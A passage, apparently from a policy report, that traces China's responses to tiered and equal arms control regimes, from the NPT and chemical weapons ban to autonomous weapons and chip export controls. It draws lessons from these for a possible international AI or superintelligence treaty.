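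The commentator objected mainly to the treaty's tiers, which let the two superpowers go on making and stockpiling nuclear weapons while the other parties lost the right to develop them for self-defence and faced restrictions even on peaceful nuclear energy. The commentator likened this to the proverb that magistrates may burn down houses but ordinary people may not light a lamp. The superpowers had not even promised to refrain from using nuclear weapons against the countries they were disarming. They offered "nuclear protection" instead, which the commentator dismissed as a trick to turn those countries into protectorates. The commentator also complained that Washington and Moscow were building "an anti-China encirclement" by extending a nuclear umbrella to India and other neighbours of China.

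The commentary does not mention that the treaty put China in the upper tier. China had tested a nuclear weapon in 1964, so it could have joined and kept its arsenal. If China's position in the tiers were enough to explain its response, it should have accepted the treaty.

China had several reasons to refuse the treaty. It would have let China keep a weapon that it already had and that nobody could take away. In return, China would have had to promise not to help other countries get the bomb, at a time when its official press was predicting with some satisfaction that the nuclear monopoly "will certainly be broken again". Beijing also had no say in the treaty and could not even vote on the text, because Taipei still held the Chinese seat at the UN in 1968. The treaty's two main sponsors were also China's principal enemies. Jiang, a scholar at Fudan University in Shanghai, writes in *What is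 nuclear order?* (2026) that China had faced American nuclear coercion in the 1950s and a Soviet nuclear threat in the 1960s, and that it regarded the NPT as an instrument of the two superpowers' hegemony.

China may therefore have sincerely objected to unequal rules, but its refusal can be explained without such an objection. The government was also in the middle of the Cultural Revolution and saw little value in international institutions. The same issue of the magazine gave pages of admiring coverage to student uprisings from Rome to Tokyo. Chinese diplomats today work in a very different system.

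France, like China, had tested in time to qualify for the upper tier but stayed out until 1992. Jiang notes that both countries strongly criticised the nuclear order when the treaty was new. France was a Western power that did not claim to speak for the developing world. That two such different governments refused the same privilege suggests that resentment of rules made in Washington and Moscow mattered at least as much as concern for the countries in the lower tier.

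### What changed by 1992

Beijing gained China's UN seat and veto in 1971. After 1978 its leaders opened the economy to foreign trade and investment and changed their nuclear diplomacy. China joined the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) on 1 January 1984. The IAEA's *Country Factsheets* shows that China has sat on the agency's governing board continuously since then, whereas most members have to rotate. China also voluntarily placed civilian nuclear facilities under IAEA safeguards, according to its Ministry of Foreign Affairs. By the late 1980s, China was helping to run the agency that inspected the NPT's lower tier, although it had not joined the treaty.

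Chinese accounts date the change of mind to that decade. Jiang gives three reasons: Beijing wanted to join the international system, it came to see that the spread of nuclear weapons could disrupt its own development, and staying outside the treaty was hurting its diplomacy and reputation. It also accepted that complete disarmament would not happen soon. In *27 years on, China is still committed to the NPT treaty*, the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN describes the change in more idealistic terms, saying Beijing "realized" that the treaty was essentially good for peace and development.

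If Beijing no longer opposed the treaty by the 1980s, something else must explain why it joined only in 1992. The most likely explanation is diplomatic isolation. After the army killed protesters in Beijing in June 1989, Western governments imposed sanctions and suspended high-level visits, and China needed to show it was a responsible partner. Then France announced in 1991 that it would join, which would have left China as the only one of the five recognised nuclear powers outside the treaty.

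Premier Li Peng announced China's decision in August 1991 to the visiting Japanese prime minister, Toshiki Kaifu. The choice of audience fits this explanation, since Kaifu was the first leader of a major industrial democracy to visit China since the killings. Li said China would sign to promote the "comprehensive prohibition and thorough destruction" of nuclear weapons, the Los Angeles Times reported in *China Agrees to Sign Global Nuclear Treaty*. The White House welcomed the decision as something it had long sought. China's legislature approved it in December, and China acceded on 9 March 1992. France followed on 3 August, according to the US Department of State's *Accession by France to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1992).

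Li's stated purpose let China join without disowning what it had said in 1968. If the NPT was a step towards abolishing nuclear weapons, its two tiers were a temporary evil. But nothing in the treaty had changed to make that view of it more plausible.

China quickly came to enjoy its place among the treaty's five nuclear-weapon states. On 23 September 1992, six months after China joined, the United States hosted a dinner for the five. *US Hosted Dinner for NPT Nuclear Weapon States* (Burk, 1992), an American government memorandum, records that the United States, Britain and Russia used the dinner to brief China and France on the coming 1995 conference about extending the treaty. China supported indefinite extension, although a government that regarded the tiers as a temporary evil could have pressed at that conference for a short extension, or for one that depended on progress towards disarmament.

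The same year, China reversed itself on another complaint from 1968. In a statement transmitted by Li Zhaoxing (1995), in *Letter dated 25 April 1995*, it promised never to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against states without them. That was consistent with its old position, since the People's Daily had accused the superpowers of withholding this pledge. But China also promised, as a permanent member of the Security Council, to see that the Council helped any non-nuclear state that came under nuclear attack. In 1968 the People's Daily had treated a similar offer from Washington, Moscow and London as a way to control weaker countries.

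China later joined the Zangger Committee, a group of nuclear exporters that decides which sales require safeguards. Gill and Medeiros, in *Foreign and Domestic Influences on China's Arms Control and Nonproliferation Policies*, describe the 1990s as "a remarkable evolution", in which China signed three major arms control treaties it had "lambasted for years": the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the ban on chemical weapons and the ban on all nuclear tests.

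### Defending the treaty from inside

By 2026 Beijing was speaking of the NPT as established powers usually do. At the treaty's Review Conference in New York that spring, Sun Xiaobo called it "the cornerstone of the international nuclear disarmament and non-proliferation regime" (*Statement by Sun Xiaobo, Director-General of the Department of Arms Control*, 2026). A year earlier, China had urged states outside the treaty to join "as non-nuclear-weapon States as soon as possible" and to open all their nuclear facilities to inspection (*Statement on Nuclear Non-proliferation by Delegation of China*, 2025). One of those states is India. China was therefore asking its neighbour to disarm and join the treaty's lower tier, although China itself had once refused to join even in the upper tier, as a nuclear-weapon state.

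Beijing still uses much of its 1968 vocabulary, but now to criticize the way Washington applies the treaty. Sun accused "one certain country" of seeking absolute strategic superiority and condemned attacks on nuclear sites under IAEA safeguards, a reference to the American and Israeli strikes on Iran. He called for an end to NATO's nuclear-sharing arrangements and denounced "double standards" over AUKUS, the agreement for the United States and Britain to supply Australia with nuclear-powered submarines. In the 2025 statement, the Chinese delegation objected that AUKUS would transfer tons of weapons-grade uranium to a non-nuclear-weapon state. It also opposed attempts to "stretch the national security concept" and to use export controls as geopolitical tools, almost the same words Chinese officials use about American restrictions on AI.

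China has double standards of its own, and now defends non-proliferation most energetically against its rivals' allies. Sun warned at length that Japan might acquire nuclear weapons, and asked for stricter oversight of Japan, which he described as "a defeated country in World War II". Ranking Japan below other states in this way is hard to reconcile with the legal equality of states. Sun didn't mention North Korea, which already has nuclear weapons. In 2025 China had criticised unnamed countries for a one-sided emphasis on North Korean denuclearisation. CGTN (2026) reported that on 12 May, during discussion of the conference's draft outcome, the Chinese representative again raised a non-nuclear country whose politicians had advocated acquiring nuclear weapons.

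The conference ended on 22 May, the third in a row to end without an agreed document. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) attributes this largely to a dispute between the United States and Iran over a sentence declaring that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. China's representative regretted the outcome but said the treaty remained the cornerstone of disarmament and non-proliferation.

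China had already lost some of what it wanted. According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), the last draft had dropped the mention of no first use and the expressions of concern about nuclear sharing. It also left out criticism of states that were modernising and expanding their arsenals, which suited Beijing better. At the close of the conference, the European Union's representative complained of China's "opaque nuclear build-up".

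### The largest arsenals first

China still says it wants to abolish nuclear weapons, in the words it used in the 1960s. The Chinese delegation (2026) began its 1 May statement on disarmament by recalling that China had always stood for the "complete prohibition and thorough destruction" of nuclear weapons. In practice, China asks the states with the largest arsenals, the United States and Russia, to make further cuts first and so create the conditions for the other nuclear-weapon states to join in.

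The United States and Russia each have several thousand warheads, while China has several hundred. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs wrote in its national report to the conference, *Implementation of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2026), that asking China to join three-way disarmament talks at this stage was "not fair, reasonable, or realistic". Sun described an American proposal for a multilateral dialogue on arms control as an attempt to shift responsibility onto others, and said of such attempts, "China has no interest in them."

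China's position is weak because it sets no threshold. Neither Sun nor the delegation on 1 May said how far the two largest arsenals would have to fall before China would negotiate over its own. China asks the others to cut while it continues to build. It describes its force as the minimum that national security requires, but it decides for itself what the minimum is. Mukhatzhanova (2026), in *Key Issues for the 2026 NPT Review Conference*, notes that all five nuclear-weapon states are modernising their arsenals and that the long decline in warhead numbers has stopped. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026. If China's condition is that the largest arsenals shrink first, that condition is becoming less likely to be met.

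The demand also complicates Beijing's language about "equal rules", because in nuclear disarmament it wants the strongest states to take on the heaviest duties. The argument for this is respectable, since equal percentage cuts would preserve the existing ranking and a freeze would make it permanent. But it means that a treaty can treat all states alike and still be unfair in Beijing's view. Applied to AI, the same reasoning would require the country with the most computing power to stop first, while China kept building for a time. American negotiators would probably see that as a request to give up their lead.

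China has also been cautious about inspection. Its national report supports verification of nuclear disarmament in principle but rejects a single template for all treaties and wants transparency to remain voluntary. Jiang explains that China has traditionally kept its arsenal small and revealed little about it, because uncertainty strengthens its deterrent. Inspections are riskier for a state that is behind than for one that is ahead, because they may reveal how weak it is. China could have the same concern about inspections of AI data centres, under an equal ban as much as under a tiered treaty.

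### Reading the 24 years

China joined the treaty almost 24 years after the People's Daily commentary. The treaty's terms had not changed, so what had happened to China in the meantime must explain its change of position.

Principle explains China's conduct best in 1968, when China turned down a privilege and objected on behalf of the countries that did not get one. It explains China's later conduct poorly. A government opposed to unequal rules might have joined reluctantly in 1992 because it saw the treaty as a step towards disarmament, as Li Peng said, but it is harder to see why it would then have supported making the treaty permanent.

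The explanation from position covers both periods if position includes influence over the rules as well as formal rank. In 1968 the NPT placed China in the upper tier, but two hostile superpowers had written the terms and the UN did not recognise the government in Beijing. By 1992 China had a veto in the Security Council and a seat on the IAEA's board. Its formal rank under the treaty had not changed, but it could now use that rank to influence how the rules developed. This explanation also accounts for France, which the explanation from principle does not.

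The record also fits the explanation that China acted according to its needs. China objected to the test ban when it needed to test, ignored the NPT when the treaty offered it nothing, and joined when membership would help its trade and reputation. The NPT is only a weak test of this explanation, though, because it never required China to give up a weapon it had.

On balance, the case suggests that China would accept a tiered AI treaty that placed it in the upper tier, but only if it had helped write the treaty and gained something new from it. An agreement drafted by Washington and its allies, with a place for China added at the end, would resemble the Non-Proliferation Treaty as offered in 1968, which China denounced.

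The precedent is least reassuring for advocates of tiers on timing. The NPT could survive China's long absence because China was already a nuclear power, and its refusal to sign did not stop other countries from accepting the lower tier. More than 150 states had joined by August 1992. An AI treaty could not wait as long for China. If China stayed out for even two years, states in the lower tier could download Chinese open-weight models and obtain much of what the treaty forbade them to build.

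## Equal bans put to China: chemical weapons, nuclear tests, nuclear weapons and autonomous weapons

Since the early 1990s, China has been offered four bans that set the same terms for every country. They are a better test than the NPT of how Beijing treats a rule that requires it to give something up. China joined the ban on chemical weapons at the start. It signed the ban on nuclear tests but has never ratified it, and it refused to join the ban on nuclear weapons. It says it supports a ban on autonomous weapons, but has defined them so narrowly that few weapons would qualify.

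### Chemical weapons: an equal ban with inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention has no privileged tier. It bans every party from developing, making, stockpiling or using chemical weapons, and requires any party that has them to destroy them. China signed the convention the day it opened for signature in January 1993. It completed ratification on 25 April 1997, the same day as the United States and four days before the convention took effect, which made China an original party.

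The burden of the equal rule fell mainly on other countries. Russia declared about 40,000 tonnes of chemical agents and the United States about 28,000, and both spent decades destroying them. China declared former production sites but no stockpile. It already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, so chemical weapons would have added little to its security. Staying out would also have been expensive for China's large chemical industry, because members had to stop trading certain industrial chemicals with non-members in 2000.

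China also gained a legal claim against Japan, a clearer benefit than it gets from most arms control treaties. The convention requires a state that abandoned chemical weapons on another's territory to provide everything needed to destroy them. The 2025 white paper *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era*, from China's State Council Information Office, counts 1,791 documented Japanese chemical attacks during the Second World War, with more than 200,000 casualties. It says munitions left behind have poisoned over 2,000 people since the war, and that Japan has missed four deadlines for destroying them.

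In return, China opened its factories to foreign inspectors. By the end of 2024, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the convention, had carried out 701 inspections in China, or about 25 a year, including 508 at civilian industrial sites. The white paper describes this total as the highest of any member. It also notes that China has the most declared industrial facilities, so the figure reflects the size of its chemical industry as well as its willingness to admit inspectors. Still, China's acceptance of these inspections and its boasting about their number suggest that it does not regard all foreign inspection as an affront to its sovereignty.

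Beijing was much less comfortable with challenge inspections, in which one member accuses another of cheating and asks the OPCW to search a site at short notice. The search goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's Executive Council votes to stop it. In a declaration on signing the convention, China warned members not to abuse these inspections at the expense of security interests unrelated to chemical weapons. When it ratified, it added that it firmly opposed any abuse of verification that endangered its sovereignty. No member has requested a challenge inspection, so China has so far had to accept only routine visits to sites it declared itself.

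The same declarations called for abolishing all export controls inconsistent with the convention. The obvious target was the Australia Group, a group of mostly Western states that coordinate their export controls on materials for chemical and biological weapons. The group, which China isn't a member of, carried on after 1997, so Chinese buyers could still face its restrictions even if they complied fully with a treaty that set the same rules for every party.

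China joined anyway, and its tone has since softened. The government says in the white paper that it keeps in contact with the Australia Group, and urges such bodies to remain technical and not to interfere with peaceful trade. It has kept up the complaint inside the OPCW, where in May 2023 it and 14 other members proposed removing "excessive restrictions" on developing countries' access to chemical materials and equipment. This precedent is encouraging for advocates of an equal AI ban, since American chip controls might well stay in place under such a ban. But chemical export controls never threatened an industry as important to Beijing as AI.

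China has also brought its language on AI into the OPCW, the chemical weapons body. Its October 2024 statement to the Executive Council, *中国代表团在禁化武组织第107届执理会第10项议题“新兴技术”下的发言*, applied the 2023 initiative's call for equal rights, opportunities and rules to discussions of AI and chemistry. The statement offered training and cooperation but did not address how AI might change inspections.

### Nuclear tests: signed in 1996, still not ratified

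The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) forbids all nuclear explosions, including underground ones. Like the 1963 treaty, it stopped everyone at a point that suited the countries that were ahead. By 1996 the United States had carried out more than 1,000 tests, the Soviet Union more than 700 and China fewer than 50.

China bargained hard over the text in Geneva between 1994 and 1996:

- It wanted an exemption for peaceful nuclear explosions, such as blasting for canals or mines, and was almost alone in this. In June 1996 it gave way, in exchange for a clause that allows a later conference to reconsider the question.
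- It asked the nuclear powers to promise not to use nuclear weapons first. The final text contains no such promise.
- It opposed letting a government demand an inspection on the strength of its own satellites and spies, since the United States had far more of both. The treaty permits such evidence but excludes espionage.
- It wanted a two-thirds vote of the treaty's 51-member Executive Council before any on-site inspection. The negotiators settled on 30 votes.
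- With Russia and Britain, it insisted that the treaty take effect only after all the states with significant nuclear technology had ratified it. The final list has 44 names, including India, Pakistan and Israel.

The first of these concessions bears most directly on AI. China had claimed a right to a peaceful technology but gave it up under a ban that applied to everyone, so the claim was not absolute. China had no large programme of peaceful nuclear explosions to lose, but the claim resembled the "right to development" that it now asserts for AI.

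China was much more guarded about its nuclear sites than about its chemical plants, as the voting rules for inspections show. A challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention proceeds unless a large majority objects, while an inspection under the CTBT proceeds only if a majority approves, so an accused state can block it with far fewer supporters.

China kept testing nuclear weapons about twice a year while its diplomats negotiated the test ban treaty. It exploded its last device on 29 July 1996, announced a moratorium and signed the treaty on 24 September, the day it opened. This timing is good evidence that China agreed to stop because it had finished the tests it most wanted. But that can't be the whole explanation, because China still accepted a lasting disadvantage: American weapons designers kept the data from about twenty times as many explosions. China probably also wanted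 to avoid being blamed for wrecking the treaty.

Ratification of the CTBT has stalled for three decades. The US Senate voted the treaty down in 1999, and China, which had said it would ratify, has since left the matter with its legislature. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The treaty is still not in force because nine of the 44 required ratifications are missing, including those of China, the United States and Russia. The white paper nevertheless lists the CTBT among the treaties that China "has joined". In the same paper, the government says that China honours its moratorium, supports early entry into force and is carrying out "domestic preparatory work".

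In the meantime China has accepted part of the verification system. The treaty's organisation in Vienna has certified five seismic and radionuclide stations in China since December 2016, and it certified an infrasound station at Kunming in August 2025. But no country can demand an on-site inspection until the treaty takes effect. So when the United States accused China in February 2026 of a secret low-yield test in 2020, which Beijing denied, American officials could not ask for inspectors under the treaty.

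Chinese officials have never formally made their ratification of the nuclear test ban treaty conditional on America's, but they have behaved as if it were. If a superintelligence ban reached the same stage, Beijing might sign early, stop the work it could do without, and ratify only after Washington had.

### Nuclear weapons: the ban China said it wanted

The 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons comes closest to what Zhou Enlai proposed in 1963. It bans all parties from developing, testing, possessing, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons, and it has no special class of nuclear-weapon states. Most of its supporters are in the Global South. A government that objected to unequal nuclear rules on principle should have found it attractive.

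In December 2016 the UN General Assembly voted by 113 to 35, with 13 abstentions, to open negotiations on a treaty banning nuclear weapons. China abstained, while the other four recognised nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, Britain and France) voted against. China did not take part in the negotiations in New York, where 122 states adopted the treaty on 7 July 2017. The treaty took effect in January 2021 and has more than 70 parties, none of which has nuclear weapons.

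China moved from abstention to open opposition in October 2018, when it joined the other four NPT nuclear-weapon states in a statement that they would not "support, sign or ratify" the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. The five argued that the treaty ignored the security conditions that made states rely on nuclear weapons, risked undermining the NPT and would not eliminate a single weapon. They also denied that it set any new norm or contributed to customary law. China could have stayed out of the treaty without endorsing this last argument. The following January it hosted a conference of the five in Beijing, and its white paper describes their meetings as a way to protect the structure of the NPT.

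Beijing said that disarmament had to proceed step by step, through existing consensus-based forums, and without reducing any state's security. This position is reasonable, because if China had joined the treaty alone, it would have had to destroy its arsenal while the United States and Russia kept thousands of warheads, and no commitment to equality requires that. But China could have joined the negotiations in New York and proposed that the treaty take effect only after every nuclear-armed state had ratified it. It had insisted on a very similar condition for the CTBT. Such a proposal would have protected China's security and tested its rivals' intentions, and China's failure to make one suggests that Beijing did not want the question settled.

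In the white paper, the government again calls for a legal instrument to abolish nuclear weapons, but it doesn't mention the treaty that already prohibits them. The omission seems deliberate, because the paper lists many less important agreements.

China valued its nuclear weapons, and when smaller countries proposed a ban that would apply equally to all, it sided with the other four recognized nuclear powers. The view that China acts on principle does not explain this choice well.

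A proposed treaty to end the production of fissile material, the uranium and plutonium used in bombs, would apply equally to all countries but freeze China's stock well below America's and Russia's. China is the only one of the five recognised nuclear powers that has not declared a halt to production. In the white paper it supports negotiations, provided that they include "all key stakeholders" and take place in the Conference on Disarmament, where any member can block them.

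China has been more enthusiastic about equal bans it drafted itself. In January 1994 it sent the other four nuclear powers a draft treaty in which all five would promise not to use nuclear weapons first. China had already made that promise, so the treaty would have required little change from China, while the United States would have had to change how it protects its allies. China and Russia also proposed a treaty in 2008, revised in 2014, against placing weapons in outer space or using force against satellites. The draft would not ban building or keeping ground-launched anti-satellite missiles like the one China tested in 2007. In 2025 a UN committee voted 123 to 52 for a resolution that urged work based on this draft, according to the United Nations.

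### Autonomous weapons: a ban on almost nothing

Autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person's approval for each strike, are the closest of the four to AI governance. In April 2018 Chinese diplomats surprised many campaigners by calling for a protocol to ban the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, though not their development.

The definition explains how China could make the offer while its armed forces were investing heavily in military AI. In a 2022 working paper, summarised in the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), China said that a weapon belongs in the prohibited class only if it has five traits at once:

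1. It is lethal.
2. It is fully autonomous, with no possibility of human intervention while it carries out its task.
3. Nobody can stop it once it has started.
4. Its effects are indiscriminate.
5. It evolves in ways that people do not control.

Suppose an army launches a drone that searches an area for several hours and attacks whatever it identifies as a tank, without human approval. China's ban would not cover the drone if an operator could recall it, because it would lack the third trait. The ban would also not cover a drone that nobody could recall but whose software stayed fixed, because it would lack the fifth. A weapon with all five traits would be of little use to any commander, and the laws of war already forbid weapons that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians, so the ban would place almost no new limits on China's armed forces.

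China would regulate all other autonomous weapons by requiring "appropriate" human involvement. Gerald Mako argues in the Lieber Institute article that this standard accommodates weapons that a person only supervises and leaves room for much of what China is developing. The wording can also be defended, because any military will resist giving up ordinary air defences that fire automatically at missiles, and a ban would protect no one if no country with the weapons signed it. But China could have exempted those systems by name and left a much larger class of weapons under the ban.

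*Silver Tongued*, a master's thesis, compares 15 Chinese documents written for foreign audiences with 16 written for domestic ones (Ellis, 2026). It concludes that the gap between China's diplomacy and its military plans is deliberate hedging, with Beijing promising regulation abroad while keeping the freedom to govern these weapons on its own terms at home.

China is cautious about timing as well as definition. In October 2025 its Ministry of Foreign Affairs said it supported negotiating a binding instrument "when the conditions are mature". It wanted the talks to remain in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty to which governments add protocols on particular weapons. Its members decide by consensus, so China can block any proposal.

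The next month a UN General Assembly committee voted 156 to 5, with 8 abstentions, for a resolution urging members of the convention to complete the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiation". China abstained, and the United States and Russia voted against. In *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025), Stop Killer Robots called the text modest and regretted that it did not launch negotiations. The full Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December by 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions, according to the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025).

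Pressure for a treaty increased in 2026. *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (Geo News, 2026) reported in September that nearly 130 countries had agreed on a text defining the weapons. On 29 October the General Assembly committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on the convention's members to "advance to negotiations". *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) lists the five opponents as the United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel. China was not among them, so it voted for the resolution, abstained or did not vote.

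The convention's members met in Geneva three weeks later, and most of them supported a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. According to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), the two governments weakened the text until, early on the last morning, Russia refused even the word "negotiate". The members agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose legal status is unsettled. Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also attributes the weaker outcome to Russian opposition.

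The result suits China very well. China keeps its reputation as a supporter of a ban, its rivals take the blame for the delay, and it still has a veto over whatever comes next. That doesn't prove that China wanted the talks to fail, but a government in favour of an early treaty would have had reason to vote for the mild resolution of 2025.

### Three summits on military AI

Since 2023 a separate series of summits has produced non-binding statements on military AI. China's support weakened as the texts became more detailed. At The Hague in February 2023, China joined the United States and about 60 other countries in a general call to use military AI responsibly. It attended the Seoul summit in September 2024 but did not endorse the "Blueprint for Action", which the United States supported. Fortune's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024) reported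 that the blueprint called for human control over all actions concerning the use of nuclear weapons.

The headline is an exaggeration, since the blueprint was not binding and covered much more than nuclear weapons. China evidently did not oppose the nuclear principle, because it agreed to a similar one directly with the United States two months later. It seems to have objected to the rest of the blueprint or to the forum, where mostly Western-aligned hosts had led the drafting.

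Neither China nor the United States signed the declaration on responsible military AI at the February 2026 summit in A Coruña, Spain. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* reports that only 35 of the 85 countries present did. Li Chijiang, the head of the Chinese delegation, told the summit that relevant weapons must always remain under human control and that countries should give up their obsession with absolute military advantage. He also said China would continue to develop military AI according to its security needs.

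The Foreign Ministry's account of the summit did not explain the refusal. Jin Liang, a reporter for Beijing Daily, suggested reasons for it: the principles were vague, they might lock in the lead of the countries that had started early, and China was catching up quickly and needed room to develop its own systems. Jin also pointed out that neither great power could check whether the other was complying. These are a journalist's views, though Beijing Daily is the newspaper of the city's Communist Party committee. They closely match China's 1963 complaint about the test ban.

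Chinese scholars have suggested narrower bans. Jiang (2025), in *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies*, proposes banning unmanned vehicles from carrying nuclear weapons. China and the United States would first agree not to deploy them in the Taiwan Strait, the South China Sea and other disputed areas, then consult other states about a worldwide ban and eventually a treaty. The proposal is Jiang's own, but starting with two rivals that accept the same limit is a more plausible route to an equal ban than another UN vote.

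### What China lets inspectors see

Whether China accepts on-site inspection depends on what the inspectors might find. It has admitted them to chemical plants and civilian nuclear facilities but has never let them count its warheads. In the white paper, China says that "transparency in intentions and policies" matters most at present. On that view, a published promise not to use nuclear weapons first counts as transparency, even though outsiders can't verify it.

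Rust (2025), in *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control*, warned that the white paper might disappoint readers who wanted more detail about China's arsenal. The lack of detail matters more than it would have twenty years ago because, as the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *The Chinese white paper on arms control in the “new era”* notes, this was China's first statement of nuclear policy since the rapid growth of its nuclear forces became public.

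On biological weapons, by contrast, China calls for a binding protocol with "an effective verification mechanism". The United States rejected a draft of such a protocol in 2001, so China has been able to support inspections without expecting to face them soon.

Data centres would be more sensitive to inspect than chemical plants but less sensitive than missile bases. Most are commercial, and Beijing might tolerate routine visits to check what kind of computing takes place in them. But they could also hold military models or smuggled American chips. China's record suggests that it would accept a list of declared sites and routine visits before it accepted an American official's right to demand a search. A ban on superintelligence would probably need both routine visits and searches on demand, because a government that wanted to cheat would be unlikely to declare the site.

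### Climate: where China defends unequal duties

In climate diplomacy, Beijing has argued for tiers. The 1992 climate convention gives states "common but differentiated responsibilities", meaning that rich countries must do more because they caused most of the earlier warming. The 1997 Kyoto Protocol set binding emissions targets only for developed countries. China had none, although it became the world's largest emitter about ten years later. The 2015 Paris Agreement requires every country to submit a plan, but China still insists that it is a developing country and that developed countries have a duty to provide finance.

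There is a serious moral argument for the principle, and poorer countries with no prospect of rivalling America defend it too. As in nuclear disarmament, China accepts being classed below the leading states when that means lighter obligations, but objects when it means fewer rights.

### What went with acceptance

The four bans differ in several ways that seem to have mattered to Beijing:

| Ban | China's response | Military value of what it would give up | Whether its main rivals were bound | Inspection |
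|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons | Joined as an original party | Low | Yes | Routine visits to declared sites |
| Nuclear tests | Signed, not ratified | Lower after its 1996 tests | Only by signature | Monitoring stations; no on-site inspections until the treaty is in force |
| Nuclear weapons | Refused | High | No | Verified destruction of its arsenal |
| Autonomous weapons | Supports a ban on a narrow class | Very low for that class, high for the rest | No | None agreed |

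China fully accepted a ban only when the weapon had little military value to it, its rivals took on the same obligations and it could tolerate the inspections. When the weapon mattered more, China either stayed out of the ban or kept its programmes outside the ban's definition. These four cases can't show which condition mattered most, especially since the chemical weapons ban met all three and the nuclear weapons ban met none. China's military needs explain this record better than the principle of equality does, since equality alone never persuaded it to give up something it valued.

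The definition could be the easiest condition to meet for a ban on superintelligence, because the technology does not yet exist and a treaty could leave today's Chinese models alone. But the definition could also make the ban fail. If Beijing reused its approach to autonomous weapons, it might agree to prohibit only an AI that was at once superintelligent, impossible to shut down and improving itself beyond human control. A laboratory could then legally build a superintelligence if it included a way to shut it down.

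## Export controls, chip rules and China's "peaceful uses" resolutions

Governments already run tiered systems for access to technology, mostly without a treaty. States that make sensitive goods agree on what to withhold from other states, and since 2022 the United States has used export controls to keep its best AI chips out of China. A treaty on advanced AI would probably depend on the same chips and licensing offices. Beijing has argued for years that much of this system is illegitimate, though China belongs to one part of it and has built its own version.

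### The supplier clubs

Four groups of supplier states coordinate most of the world's controls on weapons-related trade. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) began after India tested a nuclear device in 1974. The Australia Group covers materials for chemical and biological weapons, and the Missile Technology Control Regime covers missiles and drones. The Wassenaar Arrangement covers conventional arms and dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Members negotiate common lists of goods, and each applies them through its own export law. They decide by consensus whom to admit.

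China belongs only to the NSG, which it joined in 2004. It applied to the missile regime the same year, but the members did not admit it, largely because Washington doubted that Beijing controlled its missile exports. It has never belonged to the Australia Group or to Wassenaar. Wassenaar replaced CoCom, the Cold War committee through which the United States and its allies restricted trade with the Soviet bloc and China, but it included Russia as a founding member.

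Inside the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), China has behaved much like other established members. It has blocked India's 2016 application to join on the ground that India hasn't signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Yet China has sold power reactors to Pakistan, which hasn't signed the treaty either. The NSG's guidelines rule out such sales to countries that do not accept inspection of all their nuclear facilities. China said the reactors were covered by an agreement it made before joining the group, but several other members disputed this.

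Beijing's criticism of the clubs is therefore selective. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China's Views and Recommendations on Promoting International Cooperation on Peaceful Uses* (2022), a submission to the UN, credits all four with an important role in non-proliferation and notes that China draws on their control lists. In it, the ministry promises to support the NSG and offers the other three "dialogue". But it complains that "certain countries" want to turn the clubs into a new CoCom. The abuses it lists include blacklists, controls on goods that appear on no agreed list, and blocked technology transfers in fields including AI and semiconductors.

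The ministry also suggested that countries explore a universal, non-discriminatory system under the General Assembly, which could host discussions of export rules and control lists for everyone. This is the closest China has come to proposing an equal alternative to the clubs, but the system would be a forum with a voluntary fund and no enforcement power. In the meantime, the ministry asked the clubs to open to all "interested and eligible" countries, so someone could still decide which countries are eligible.

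### The "peaceful uses" resolutions

China took the dispute to the UN General Assembly in 2021 with a resolution titled "Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security". *UN General Assembly panel adopts China's draft arms-control resolution* (Zhang, 2021) reported that it was China's first arms control proposal at the UN in 30 years. According to *Aukus in sights as UN backs China on peaceful transfers* (Huang), China's delegate, Geng Shuang, said that states had set up export controls with good intentions but often abused them.

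China's argument extends the NPT's promise of peaceful nuclear technology, and similar clauses in the conventions on biological and chemical weapons, to science and technology in general. *Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security* (2022), the second version of the UN General Assembly's resolution, recognises an "inalienable right of all States" to the fullest possible exchange of equipment and knowledge for peaceful purposes. It notes with concern that "undue restrictions" on exports to developing countries persist, and it urges states not to keep restrictions that conflict with obligations they have accepted. It also says that nobody should abuse the right to peaceful uses in order to spread weapons.

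The resolution is not binding, and even if it were, it would do little against American chip controls. The weapons treaties provide for exchanges in nuclear science, biology and chemistry, but no treaty entitles any country to AI chips. Even in the fields these treaties cover, no state is obliged to transfer technology, and buyers must first meet conditions such as nuclear safeguards (Stockholm International Peace Research Institute [SIPRI], 2024). China has had to turn to trade law instead, and in December 2022 it opened a World Trade Organization case against the chip controls.

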